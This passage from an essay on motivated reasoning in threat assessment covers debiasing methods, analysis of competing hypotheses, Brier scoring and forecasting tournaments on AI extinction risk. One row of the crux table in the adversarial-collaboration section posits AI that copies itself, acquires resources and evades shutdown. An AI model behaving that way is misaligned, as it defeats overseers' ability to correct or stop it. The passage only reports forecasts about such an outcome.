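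The best way to find such an assumption is to ask what someone actually observed. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the Soviet air force apparently flew the same ten bombers past the reviewing stand several times in different formations at an air display in 1955. American observers thought they had seen at least 20, and analysts inferred that there might be 40 in all. In 2002 the claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons rested mainly on one defector, codenamed Curveball, whom German intelligence, but not the CIA, had questioned.

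A rival's statements about its strength need particular care. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out that potential enemies usually have an incentive to exaggerate their strength, as Khrushchev did. They may also hide it, as the Soviet Union did with Biopreparat, so it helps to ask whether exaggerating or hiding it would suit the rival in this case.

Readers also need to know whether a number describes what a rival has, what it will probably have or what it could have at most. The State Department's figures of 75 to 125 and 200 launchers in June 1961 described different things, and someone who wanted a bigger defence budget could quote the second as if it were the first. When an agency has found nothing, it should say how much of the territory it has searched and how likely the search was to succeed. If the agency was badly wrong last time, readers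 should check whether its new estimate rests on new evidence or only on a determination not to repeat the mistake.

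## Testing your own judgement of a threat

A reader who has checked an agency's estimate still has to make up her own mind, and she may want a particular answer as much as the agency does. Asking herself whether she is biased won't help much. Pronin, Lin and Ross, in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), found that people rated themselves as less prone to various biases than the average American, their classmates or other travellers at an airport. In a follow-up study, people who had rated themselves as better than average read how a common bias could have affected those ratings. They still insisted the ratings were accurate and objective.

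Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, gives two main reasons for this blind spot. People look for bias by examining their own thoughts, but bias mostly works unconsciously, so they find little. They also assume that they see the world as it is, which implies that anyone who disagrees is biased. The colonel may examine his own thoughts, find only a sincere interest in missiles, and conclude that the campaigner is the one with an agenda.

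Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, 2025) tested 71 experts who had contributed to a European government's national risk assessment, along with 118 master's students. Both groups thought they were less biased than the average person, but people's ratings of their own bias did not correlate with their scores on puzzles that measured confirmation bias. A person's feeling of objectivity is therefore little or no evidence that she is objective. The puzzles were about neutral subjects, but someone who can't notice her bias on those is unlikely to notice a bias that protects something she cares about.

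It is better to ask questions whose answers someone else could check, and to answer as many as possible before seeing the evidence.

### Before the evidence arrives

Suppose the colonel and the campaigner hear a rumour that the rival has a secret, all-out programme to finish its missile quickly. An intelligence agency is about to report on whether the rival has been buying large amounts of carbon fibre, which goes into rocket casings but also into aircraft and wind turbines.

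The colonel and the campaigner should each start by writing down which answer they would prefer and what they would lose if it were false. The colonel might write that he would probably lose next year's budget increase if there were no crash programme. The campaigner might write that if there were one, she would have to withdraw an article and explain herself to donors. Practical consequences like these are easier to list honestly than feelings, and a colleague can add any the writer has left out. The colonel should then look hardest at the steps that raise his estimate, and the campaigner at those that lower hers. Making the list won't remove the bias, since Pronin's participants were unmoved when they read about theirs. It is also less useful to someone with reasons to prefer each answer.

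The next step is to state the claim so that it could turn out to be false. Almost no discovery would disprove "The rival is rushing to build a missile", whereas "The rival will fly the missile at least six times by the end of next year" is false if there are fewer than six flights by then. That test is a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether a forecast came true. Forecasting tournaments, in which people compete to give the most accurate probabilities, depend on such rules. But the precise claim may not test whether the rival is rushing, because an ordinary missile programme might also include six flights. The colonel could then be right about the flights and still be wrong about the crash programme.

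Both should then write down what they expect to see if the claim is true and if it is false. Suppose they agree that the chance of a crash programme is 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4, and that if there is one, the agency has an 80 per cent chance of seeing large purchases. They also need the chance of seeing such purchases if there is no crash programme. The campaigner thinks it is 50 per cent, because the rival has factories that use carbon fibre for other things. The colonel thinks it is 10 per cent. If the agency sees the purchases, updating by odds gives:

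campaigner: 1/4 × 80/50 = 0.4, or about 29 per cent

colonel: 1/4 × 80/10 = 2, or about 67 per cent

They should work out the other result too. The table shows both, with a middle figure added.

| Chance of large purchases without a crash programme | Chance of a crash programme if the agency sees purchases | Chance of a crash programme if it sees none |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 9% |
| 25% | 44% | 6% |
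| 10% | 67% | 5% |

If the colonel writes down 10 per cent before the agency reports, he commits himself to dropping to 5 per cent if it finds nothing. If he waits for the report, he can choose the figure that makes the purchases look most alarming without having committed himself to that drop. Writing the numbers down before the report won't help if he has already heard what the agency found.

### Judging the source before its result

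Suppose the agency's information comes from a shipping clerk who has copied customs records. Both readers should decide how far to trust her before they learn what the records show. They can ask how she got the records, whether records she supplied earlier proved genuine and who is paying her, then write down how often they expect such a source to be right. Intelligence agencies grade the reliability of a source with a letter and the credibility of the information with a separate number.

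In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020), 227 Canadian graduates turned such ratings into probabilities. They then used evidence with those ratings to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists, and changed their minds less than their own probabilities implied they should. Rating a source early therefore doesn't guarantee that people will use the rating.

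A result can also justify changing the clerk's rating. If the records showed the rival buying more carbon fibre than the whole world produces, anyone should trust the clerk less. The scientists in Koehler's study had a similar but weaker reason to mark down studies that contradicted their beliefs. A reader who wants to lower the clerk's rating after seeing the result should therefore write down by how much and why. She can then ask whether she would have lowered the rating as much for an equally surprising result that she liked.

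### Swapping the countries

The colonel and the campaigner disagree only about how often a rival without a crash programme would make large purchases. Few people would ask the colonel for this number. It sounds like a dull fact about the carbon fibre trade, so he and his listeners may not suspect that a wish has influenced it. But his final estimate more than doubles when this number is changed from 50 to 10 per cent.

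The swap test is to change the name of the country, keep everything else the same and judge again. The colonel imagines that a friendly country of similar size and wealth, with no crash programme, has bought the same amount of carbon fibre, and he estimates the chance of such purchases. Suppose he says 50 per cent, because the country builds aircraft. He then has to explain why he gave 10 per cent for the rival.

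He already took into account that the rival is hostile and the friendly country is not when he chose a prior of 20 per cent. If he also uses that difference to lower the chance of purchases without a crash programme, he counts it twice. A better reason to lower that chance would be that the rival has a much smaller aircraft industry and little other use for the material. If this justifies lowering the chance only to 25 per cent, and not to 10, his estimate should be 44 per cent. He can also look for records of comparable countries. If 8 of 20 without a crash programme made purchases on this scale, the chance is about 40 per cent, the likelihood ratio is 2, and his estimate should be 33 per cent.

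The campaigner should apply the same test in reverse, by imagining that her own country's air force had secretly bought the carbon fibre and denied having a crash programme. If she would then think innocent purchases on this scale were rare, she needs to explain why she thinks they are common for the rival. The test also works for companies and political parties. Someone who believes an AI company's announcement that its model is safe can imagine reading the same announcement from the company they trust least.

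The experiment with the Israeli peace proposal showed that names affect judgements, but it didn't show that people judge more accurately when they do the name swap on their own. They know which version is real, and may adjust their answer about the friendly country to match their answer about the rival. It is safer to give a colleague the facts without the names and ask for a numerical estimate.

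People also judge inconsistently for reasons unrelated to their wishes. Karvetski and Mandel's six graffiti cases included pairs with the same structure but different surface details, and participants did not judge these pairs consistently. A gap between 45 and 50 per cent may therefore be ordinary inconsistency, but a gap between 10 and 50 needs an explanation. Even then, the test doesn't show which figure is wrong. The colonel may have been too suspicious of the rival or too trusting of the friend.

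### Considering the opposite

After reading a report, a reader can test their judgement by imagining that the same source had given a different result. Suppose a clerk's records show large purchases, and a campaigner dismisses them because two months are missing. She should ask whether the missing months would have bothered her if the records had shown no purchases. She should also write down the best reasons for thinking her conclusion is wrong.

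Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested whether telling people to consider the opposite makes them less biased. One experiment looked at how people judge new evidence about social issues, and the other at how they test their impressions of someone's personality. The instruction reduced bias in both, and it worked better than telling people to be fair and unbiased. This makes sense if most people already think they are being fair, because they can consider the opposite without first noticing a bias.

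*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes two related findings. People who saw conflicting evidence before they began searching looked for less evidence that supported their own side. People also estimated probabilities more accurately when the question mentioned both possibilities, for example by asking how likely it is that the rival has a crash programme "rather than not".

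A person may have a good reason to apply different standards to two results. Someone who is almost certain that carbon fibre is useless for this type of missile should be more surprised by evidence that the rival is using it than by evidence that it isn't. Considering the opposite shows her that she is using two standards, but she still has to decide whether her prior belief justifies them. The exercise can also become a formality. A campaigner who lists three weak objections to her own view and answers them easily may end up more confident than before.

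### Reversing a proposed change

People deciding how to respond to a threat may prefer the current policy just because it is current. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a study in which electricity customers in California chose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had a much more reliable supply than the other. In each group, about 60 per cent chose the combination they already had, and only about 6 per cent chose the other group's. Bostrom and Ord accept that such findings can have other explanations, such as the cost of changing, but argue that the research as a whole suggests a widespread bias.

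The reversal test applies when someone thinks that increasing some quantity would make things worse. She should ask whether decreasing it would also make things worse. If she thinks so, she needs to explain why the present amount is the best one. Most quantities could take many values, and it would be a coincidence if the current value were better than those on either side.

Suppose satellites photograph the rival's factories 12 times a week. An official opposes increasing this to 16 because the extra pictures would overwhelm her analysts, and opposes reducing it to eight because fewer passes would miss too much. She may be right, for example if her office tried several numbers last year and 12 worked best. Bostrom and Ord also accept that the disruption of changing may outweigh the gain, or that changing may risk something much worse.

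They offer a second version, the double reversal test, for people who say that changing would cost too much. Imagine that cloud starts to spoil a quarter of the pictures, so the official orders 16 passes to keep getting 12 clear pictures. Years later the sky clears, and she gets 16. If she wouldn't cancel the four extra passes, she thinks 16 clear pictures are better than 12, and her original objection can't have been that more pictures would overwhelm the analysts. She can still object to the cost of arranging extra passes, but she should then weigh it against the benefit.

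The reversal test applies to choices about how much of something to do, so it can't show whether the rival has a crash programme, which is a question of fact. It also doesn't detect a bias in favour of change. Bostrom and Ord used it to defend technologies that would raise human intelligence, and acknowledged that their opponents could accuse them of favouring new things.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

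Intelligence agencies have a method for testing explanations called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it to counter confirmation bias. In his 1999 book chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he called it a "surprisingly effective, proven process". After the attacks of September 2001 and the errors over Iraq, an American law of 2004 required agencies to use structured techniques of this kind.

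An analyst using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) lists the possible explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side. She takes one piece of evidence at a time and scores how well it fits each explanation, from −2 for highly inconsistent to 2 for highly consistent. She removes evidence that doesn't help her choose between the explanations, then adds up only the negative scores. The explanation with the least evidence against it ranks first. Finally, she checks whether the answer would change if she had misread a few important pieces of evidence, and lists future events that would support or undermine it.

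Looking for evidence against each explanation is a sensible way to resist confirmation bias, but the scoring ignores the evidence for it. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives the example of an explanation that four pieces of evidence strongly support and one strongly contradicts. It scores −2 and ranks below an explanation that scores −1, which one piece of evidence mildly contradicts and almost nothing supports.

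The carbon fibre shows the same problem. Large purchases fit both a crash programme and a busy aircraft industry, so neither explanation gets a negative score and the purchases don't affect the total. But if such purchases are 80 per cent likely under a crash programme and 50 per cent likely under a busy aircraft industry, they should raise the probability of a crash programme from 20 to 29 per cent. The grid also has no place for the starting probability of 20 per cent.

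Dhami, Mandel and their co-authors tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) in a randomised trial with 50 British intelligence analysts. Half learned the method and used it, and the other half worked as they liked. All had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each. Based on the characteristics alone, the smallest tribe was the most likely, with a probability of about 36 per cent. But that tribe made up only 5 per cent of the population, so its probability fell to 8 per cent after allowing for the tribes' sizes. The best answer was a larger tribe, at 46 per cent.

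| | Analysts using ACH | Other analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 12% | 52% |
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Total of the four probabilities, which should be 100% | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between ratings of the clues and their real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The differences in the use of tribe sizes and in the rating of clues were statistically significant, but the other three could be due to chance. ACH made analysts much better at seeing which clues were useful, but it did not make their judgements more accurate. One reason may be that they mostly ignored the tribe sizes.

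A defender of ACH could point out that only five of the 25 analysts followed the rule of counting only the evidence against each tribe, so the trial tested ACH as analysts use it rather than as Heuer designed it. The trial also gave analysts all the possible answers, whereas in real cases much of the grid's value may come from helping them think of explanations they would have missed. And the analysts didn't care which tribe the man belonged to, so the trial can't show whether ACH keeps people from favouring the answer they want. Dhami and colleagues reply that there is little reason to expect ACH to help with messy problems if it doesn't help with a tidy one.

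Other trials have also given ACH little support. In the graffiti experiment, Karvetski and Mandel found that people using ACH were no more consistent than people using no technique. Dhami and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, with only 24 participants, in which ACH reduced confirmation bias among people without experience of analysis but not among those with experience. Wilcox and Mandel's *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) covers six experiments and concludes that ACH has little or no overall benefit and may do harm. Supporters of ACH called it proven before anyone had tested it properly, but Mandel helped to run several of these experiments and had criticised the method for years, so new trials by its supporters would be useful.

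A simpler procedure did make the British analysts' answers more accurate. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent. For example, if an analyst gave four explanations probabilities of 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent, which total 120, they would subtract 5 points from each. This reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9, and averaging only two or three analysts' answers achieved most of that further reduction.

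Averaging works because people's errors partly cancel out. It even reduced the error in answers a computer had generated at random, though it did not make their ranking of the tribes more accurate. Errors that everyone shares don't cancel out, so averaging the estimates of ten colonels who all want the same budget would not remove the bias from that wish.

### Does training reduce bias?

Another approach is to teach people about biases and let them practise avoiding bias. Tangen, Saeri and colleagues reviewed 54 randomised trials of such training in education, with 10,941 participants, and found that it reduced bias by an average of 0.26 of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a random trained person would do better than a random untrained person about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the training did nothing. *Change my mind* (2025), the University of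 Queensland's press release about the review, says that training can reverse erroneous thinking, which overstates an effect of this size.

Some courses have done better. In Morewedge and colleagues' *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), people played a computer game or watched a video about biases that matter in intelligence work. A single session reduced these biases, with medium to large effects, and the game's effects lasted at least two months. The game let players make mistakes, explained the mistakes and gave them more practice. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop, 2026) reports large reductions in four biases up to 16 months after a term-long course. The course did not reduce the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one result makes the other more likely. The study compared these students with students in other philosophy classes, so some of the difference could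 have existed before the course if students chose their classes.

Heerma van Voss and colleagues' study is closer to threat assessment because it included professional risk analysts. In about 40 minutes, they heard a 15-minute lecture on biases and worked through a business case based on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. The analysts started with less confirmation bias than the students, even on questions outside their field, and it fell by similar amounts in both groups. But after the training, the analysts still gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions, and most participants still thought they were less biased than other people.

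The study had no untrained group, and participants took the second test straight after the training. They may have improved partly because they had just practised on similar questions. Half of them took the two tests in the opposite order, so an easier second test can't explain the improvement, but practice still could.

The gap between most of these tests and a judgement like the colonel's is bigger. In a typical question, the test-taker chooses which cards to turn over to test a rule, and nobody's career depends on the answer. Training may teach the colonel to look for evidence against a hypothesis when he has no preference, but he also has to do it when the evidence would cost him his budget. The training is still worth 40 minutes of his time, as long as he doesn't assume it has removed his bias.

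### Correcting too far

People who suspect that something has influenced them may correct for it too much. Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) gave people a task that brought certain personality traits to mind, then asked them to judge someone in a seemingly unrelated task. Before the judgement, they reminded half of the people of the first task. Without a reminder, people's judgements moved towards those traits. With one, they moved the other way, apparently because people tried to remove the first task's influence and went too far. Petty and Wegener (1993), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, studied the reverse case, in which the setting makes people exaggerate a difference and they try to correct for that. Either correction can make a judgement worse if the person is wrong about the direction or size of the original bias.

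The campaigner could make this mistake with the carbon fibre. She reaches 29 per cent, notices that she wanted a low number, and decides that her wish must have lowered it. To compensate, she multiplies her odds by 4, from 0.4 to 1.6, which gives 62 per cent. This correction would be right if her wish had divided her odds by 4. But if she worked out the 29 per cent correctly, she has introduced an error almost as large as the one that took the colonel to 67 per cent.

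A conclusion isn't less likely to be true because someone welcomes it. The campaigner's preference doesn't affect whether the rival decides to have a crash programme. It is a reason to check her work again, and perhaps to ask someone with the opposite preference to check it. It is a reason to change her estimate only if the check finds a mistake, or if her past estimates in similar cases have often been too low. People who earn a reputation for honesty by reaching conclusions their own side dislikes can also start to want those conclusions for the sake of the reputation.

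The campaigner should therefore go back to the 50 per cent, the figure that wishful thinking is most likely to have influenced. She can swap the countries, look up what comparable countries buy and ask an engineer how much carbon fibre the rival's aircraft factories need. If these checks support the figure, she should accept 29 per cent, even though it is the answer she wanted.

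## Testing a claim together with people who disagree

However carefully the campaigner checks her 50 per cent estimate, the colonel will probably still think it is too high. They could settle part of the dispute by each forecasting the same events, waiting for the results and comparing scores. They would need questions both accept as fair, a date by which each question will have an answer, and a scoring rule that doesn't reward giving probabilities they don't believe.

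### Turning a dispute into forecasts

Suppose they go back to the claim that the rival will fly its missile at least six times by the end of next year. They have to agree on whether an explosion on the launch pad counts as a flight, and whose records to use if two governments publish different counts. They also need the deadline, because without it the colonel could keep saying that the sixth flight is coming.

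Small print like this can determine the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, asked a panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes for these seven famous mathematics problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the Clay Institute accepts a solution only two years or more after publication. A "yes" by the end of 2027 therefore required a solution published by the end of 2025, so he put the probability at 2 per cent. Live Science reported that in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution, found by its AI agents, to the problem on the equations of fluid flow. Anyone who had said that AI would solve such a problem by 2027 was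 right, but the 2027 question will still resolve as "no" because of the two-year rule.

Something similar happened with a question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) about when American, British or European Union authorities would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

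Once the question is clear, the colonel and the campaigner can score their answers with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result. The result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the colonel gives six flights an 80 per cent chance, the campaigner gives them 30 per cent, and the rival flies the missile only five times:

colonel: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

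campaigner: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

Lower scores are better, so the campaigner did better. If there had been six flights, the colonel would have scored 0.04 and the campaigner 0.49. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens, which is a useful standard. Rethink Priorities scored AI experts' predictions from a 2016 survey at about 0.21, only slightly better than that, although the scoring required some subjective judgements about which predictions had come true.

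The square is there to reward honesty. If the colonel really believes the chance is 80 per cent and reports a probability r, he should expect an average score of:

0.8 × (1 − r)² + 0.2 × r²

A forecaster who believes a claim is 80 per cent likely has an expected squared error of 0.16 if he reports 80 per cent, 0.1825 if he reports 95, and 0.20 if he reports either 60 or 100. The slope of this expected error with respect to his report r is 2(r − 0.8), which is zero at r = 0.8, so his best report is exactly what he believes. Under a simpler rule that scored the plain distance between forecast and result, he would expect 0.32 for reporting 80 per cent and only 0.20 for reporting 100, so he could lower his expected penalty by exaggerating.

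The Brier score encourages honest forecasts only from people who care about their score. Moving from 80 to 95 per cent would worsen the colonel's score by 0.0225 points on average, which he might accept if the higher figure helped him win his budget. A single result also proves little, because even if 80 per cent was the right forecast, the rival would fly fewer than six times in one case out of five. The two of them need many questions to learn who is the better judge, preferably on events that don't all depend on the same cause.

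### A tournament on the end of the world

The institute tried this with much larger questions in 2022. According to its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. About half were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and about half were superforecasters, people with a record of very accurate short-term predictions. They went through four stages of discussion and could earn rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

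The groups still disagreed after the discussion. The median AI expert's final forecasts were a 12 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3 per cent chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster's were 2.13 and 0.38 per cent.

*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that the institute could score by September 2025. Both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the experts had given an 8.6 per cent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. If the question is scored as yes-or-no, those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. Across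 four measures of AI progress, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology, however. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram by 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, the experts by more. One explanation is that the experts expected technology in general to advance faster, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than simple rules predicting that nothing would change or that current trends would continue, partly because many of the questions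 were about unlikely events or things that change slowly.

The organisers found no relationship between how accurately people forecast the first few years and how worried they were about 2100. They had hoped to use short-term scores to judge whose long-term warnings to believe.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Scott Alexander suggested in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, that many participants had barely met the arguments about AI and extinction before, and that a few months of discussion among a dozen other topics was too little to absorb them. The institute tested this with an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents design together, agreeing in advance which results would support each side. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the study in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

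The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 per cent. They also recruited a concerned group of 11 people, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) above 10 per cent. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that also funded AI safety work, paid for the project, and its staff recommended some of the concerned group. The participants argued on a forum for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Every fortnight, each also had a video call with an opponent, and both had to summarise the other's view. The median time spent on the project was 80 hours for sceptics and 31 for the concerned group.

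The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Little of even this small movement came from the debate. Six of the concerned group lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. A sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 333 to move from 0.1 to 25 per cent, whereas the change in the sceptics' median corresponds to a ratio of about 1.2.

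The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. They and the organisers came up with about 250, then forecast the most promising ones. For each question, they estimated the chance that an event would happen by 2030 and the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if it did. The table shows group medians for six of these questions.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Catastrophe if it happens: concerned | Catastrophe if it happens: sceptics |
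|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about it agree on a theoretical way to make AI safe | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
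| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| The American economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.1% |

The first row's question, about dangerous abilities, was the most useful for dividing the groups. The sceptics thought a finding of such abilities very unlikely, but it would have made them ten times as worried. The concerned group would have been slightly reassured if there were no such finding by 2030. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Economic growth, often discussed as a sign of how fast AI is advancing, would not have changed either group's median estimate.

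Each group would have learned most from seeing experts of its own kind change their minds. If the named safety researchers halved their estimates, the concerned group would lower its own to 6 per cent and the sceptics would not change theirs. This could be loyalty, or a sensible belief that people whose reasoning you trust change their minds only when they have learned something. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, but the forecasts alone can't show which is right.

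### Why questions about 2030 say little about 2100

Both groups gave a 5 per cent chance to a theoretical way of making AI safe, so they will get the same Brier score in 2030. If the answer is "yes", one group will think the danger has nearly gone, while the other will not change its view. A near-term question can test a distant disagreement only if the two sides expect different answers and roughly agree on what each answer would mean.

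Low estimates also leave little room for change. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1 per cent can't consistently give himself a 20 per cent chance of moving to 1 per cent by 2030, because those cases alone would make his present estimate at least 0.2 per cent. He can give himself at most a 10 per cent chance, and only if every other outcome would take his estimate to zero. He can therefore be open-minded and still expect most news to leave his estimate where it is.

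Much of the disagreement was also about timing. Both groups thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The concerned group gave a median date of 2045 for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics gave 2450. Even the earlier date is 15 years after the questions resolve in 2030. The concerned group gave a 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics 30 per cent, to a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or in human well-being.

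Nobody has a good record of forecasting this far ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), found that on some types of question experts beat simple extrapolation from past rates even 25 years ahead, though they did much worse than when forecasting up to two years ahead. That is encouraging for a question about which states will have nuclear weapons in a generation, but less so for one about the end of the century.

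### Each side's explanation

The sceptics thought their opponents had built a long theory on little evidence. They argued that many things would have to go wrong in a few decades for everyone to die, and that killing every last person is hard. One sceptic complained that the other side spent too much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity". The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would shift their views, but that arguments with many steps have a poor record as forecasts.

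The concerned group thought precedents were a poor guide to something unprecedented. They pointed out that when humans, a more intelligent species, spread across most continents, many of the large mammals there died out. They thought many things had to go right for humanity to survive. Each side therefore believed that the outcome it doubted required many things to happen, and the estimates by Carlsmith and Soares show how much two people's estimates can differ for that reason alone.

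Misunderstanding seems to explain less of the disagreement. After a median of 80 hours on the project, both groups could list most of the other side's best arguments. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* noticed that the sceptics' summaries still left out the important first point on the concerned group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right.

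Another reader thought the safety researchers had more at stake, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1 to 2 per cent. That is fair about the researchers, but superforecasters have a stake too. They owe their reputation to a method that usually starts from how often similar things have happened before, and a large concession would suggest that the method fails on a question this important.

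Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated reasoning as a possible cause, but their design could not detect it. They chose people who already disagreed, so different priors could explain anything they saw. Participants could also have failed to converge without ignoring any arguments, since an argument that doubled everyone's odds would have widened the gap between the medians by about 15 points.

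Adversarial collaborations in other fields rarely end with one side giving in either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in them. About 34 per cent said their beliefs had changed, 24 per cent said they had not, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Some of the last group said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. Those scholars could run an experiment together, but no experiment can now test a claim about the year 2100.

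### What the institute's expert panel now expects

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a monthly survey that the institute has run since 2025. The panel includes more than 330 experts on AI, economics and policy, 60 superforecasters and a sample of the American public. Because the same people return, the institute can see whether they change their minds.

Experts and superforecasters have since moved a little closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers that 264 of them gave nine months apart. They rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. Events seem to have narrowed the disagreement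 more than eight weeks of argument did in 2023, although the question was different. Both groups gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AI can match skilled professionals at non-physical work. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

In May and June 2026, the panel considered catastrophes in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert's estimates depended heavily on how fast AI advances before 2030.

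| Progress in AI up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If these estimates are consistent, the experts should learn more about the distant risk from the next few years than they would have from most of the 2023 questions. But each scenario combines many things, so speed may not account for all of the fivefold difference by 2100. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* also criticises an earlier question that made people choose between three ready-made scenarios, on the grounds that the options could influence the answer.

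The superforecasters are now more worried than the experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The experts gave 62 per cent and the public 35 per cent. The next survey, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered benefits, and its forecasts for rapid progress included a ten-year increase in life expectancy.

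AI has repeatedly improved faster than the panel expected. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had already measured one model at 3.1 hours. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, adds that in the summer top forecasters gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

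Some researchers see the underestimates of AI progress as one large mistake repeated across many questions, since progress in one AI skill usually comes with progress in others. Others suspect that starting from past rates and adjusting slightly, which works well for elections and wars, works badly for AI. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found the median forecast right or fairly close on four tests of AI ability and 20 points too low on a fifth. Specialised AI forecasting systems, which now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, have also underestimated AI progress. These systems have no careers to protect, so people could also make this mistake without a motive, though the systems may have learned human habits from their training text.

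### Team B

The best-known attempt to have opponents check an intelligence estimate went badly. By the mid-1970s, after criticism like Wohlstetter's, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, wanted an independent review. CIA director William Colby resisted, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976.

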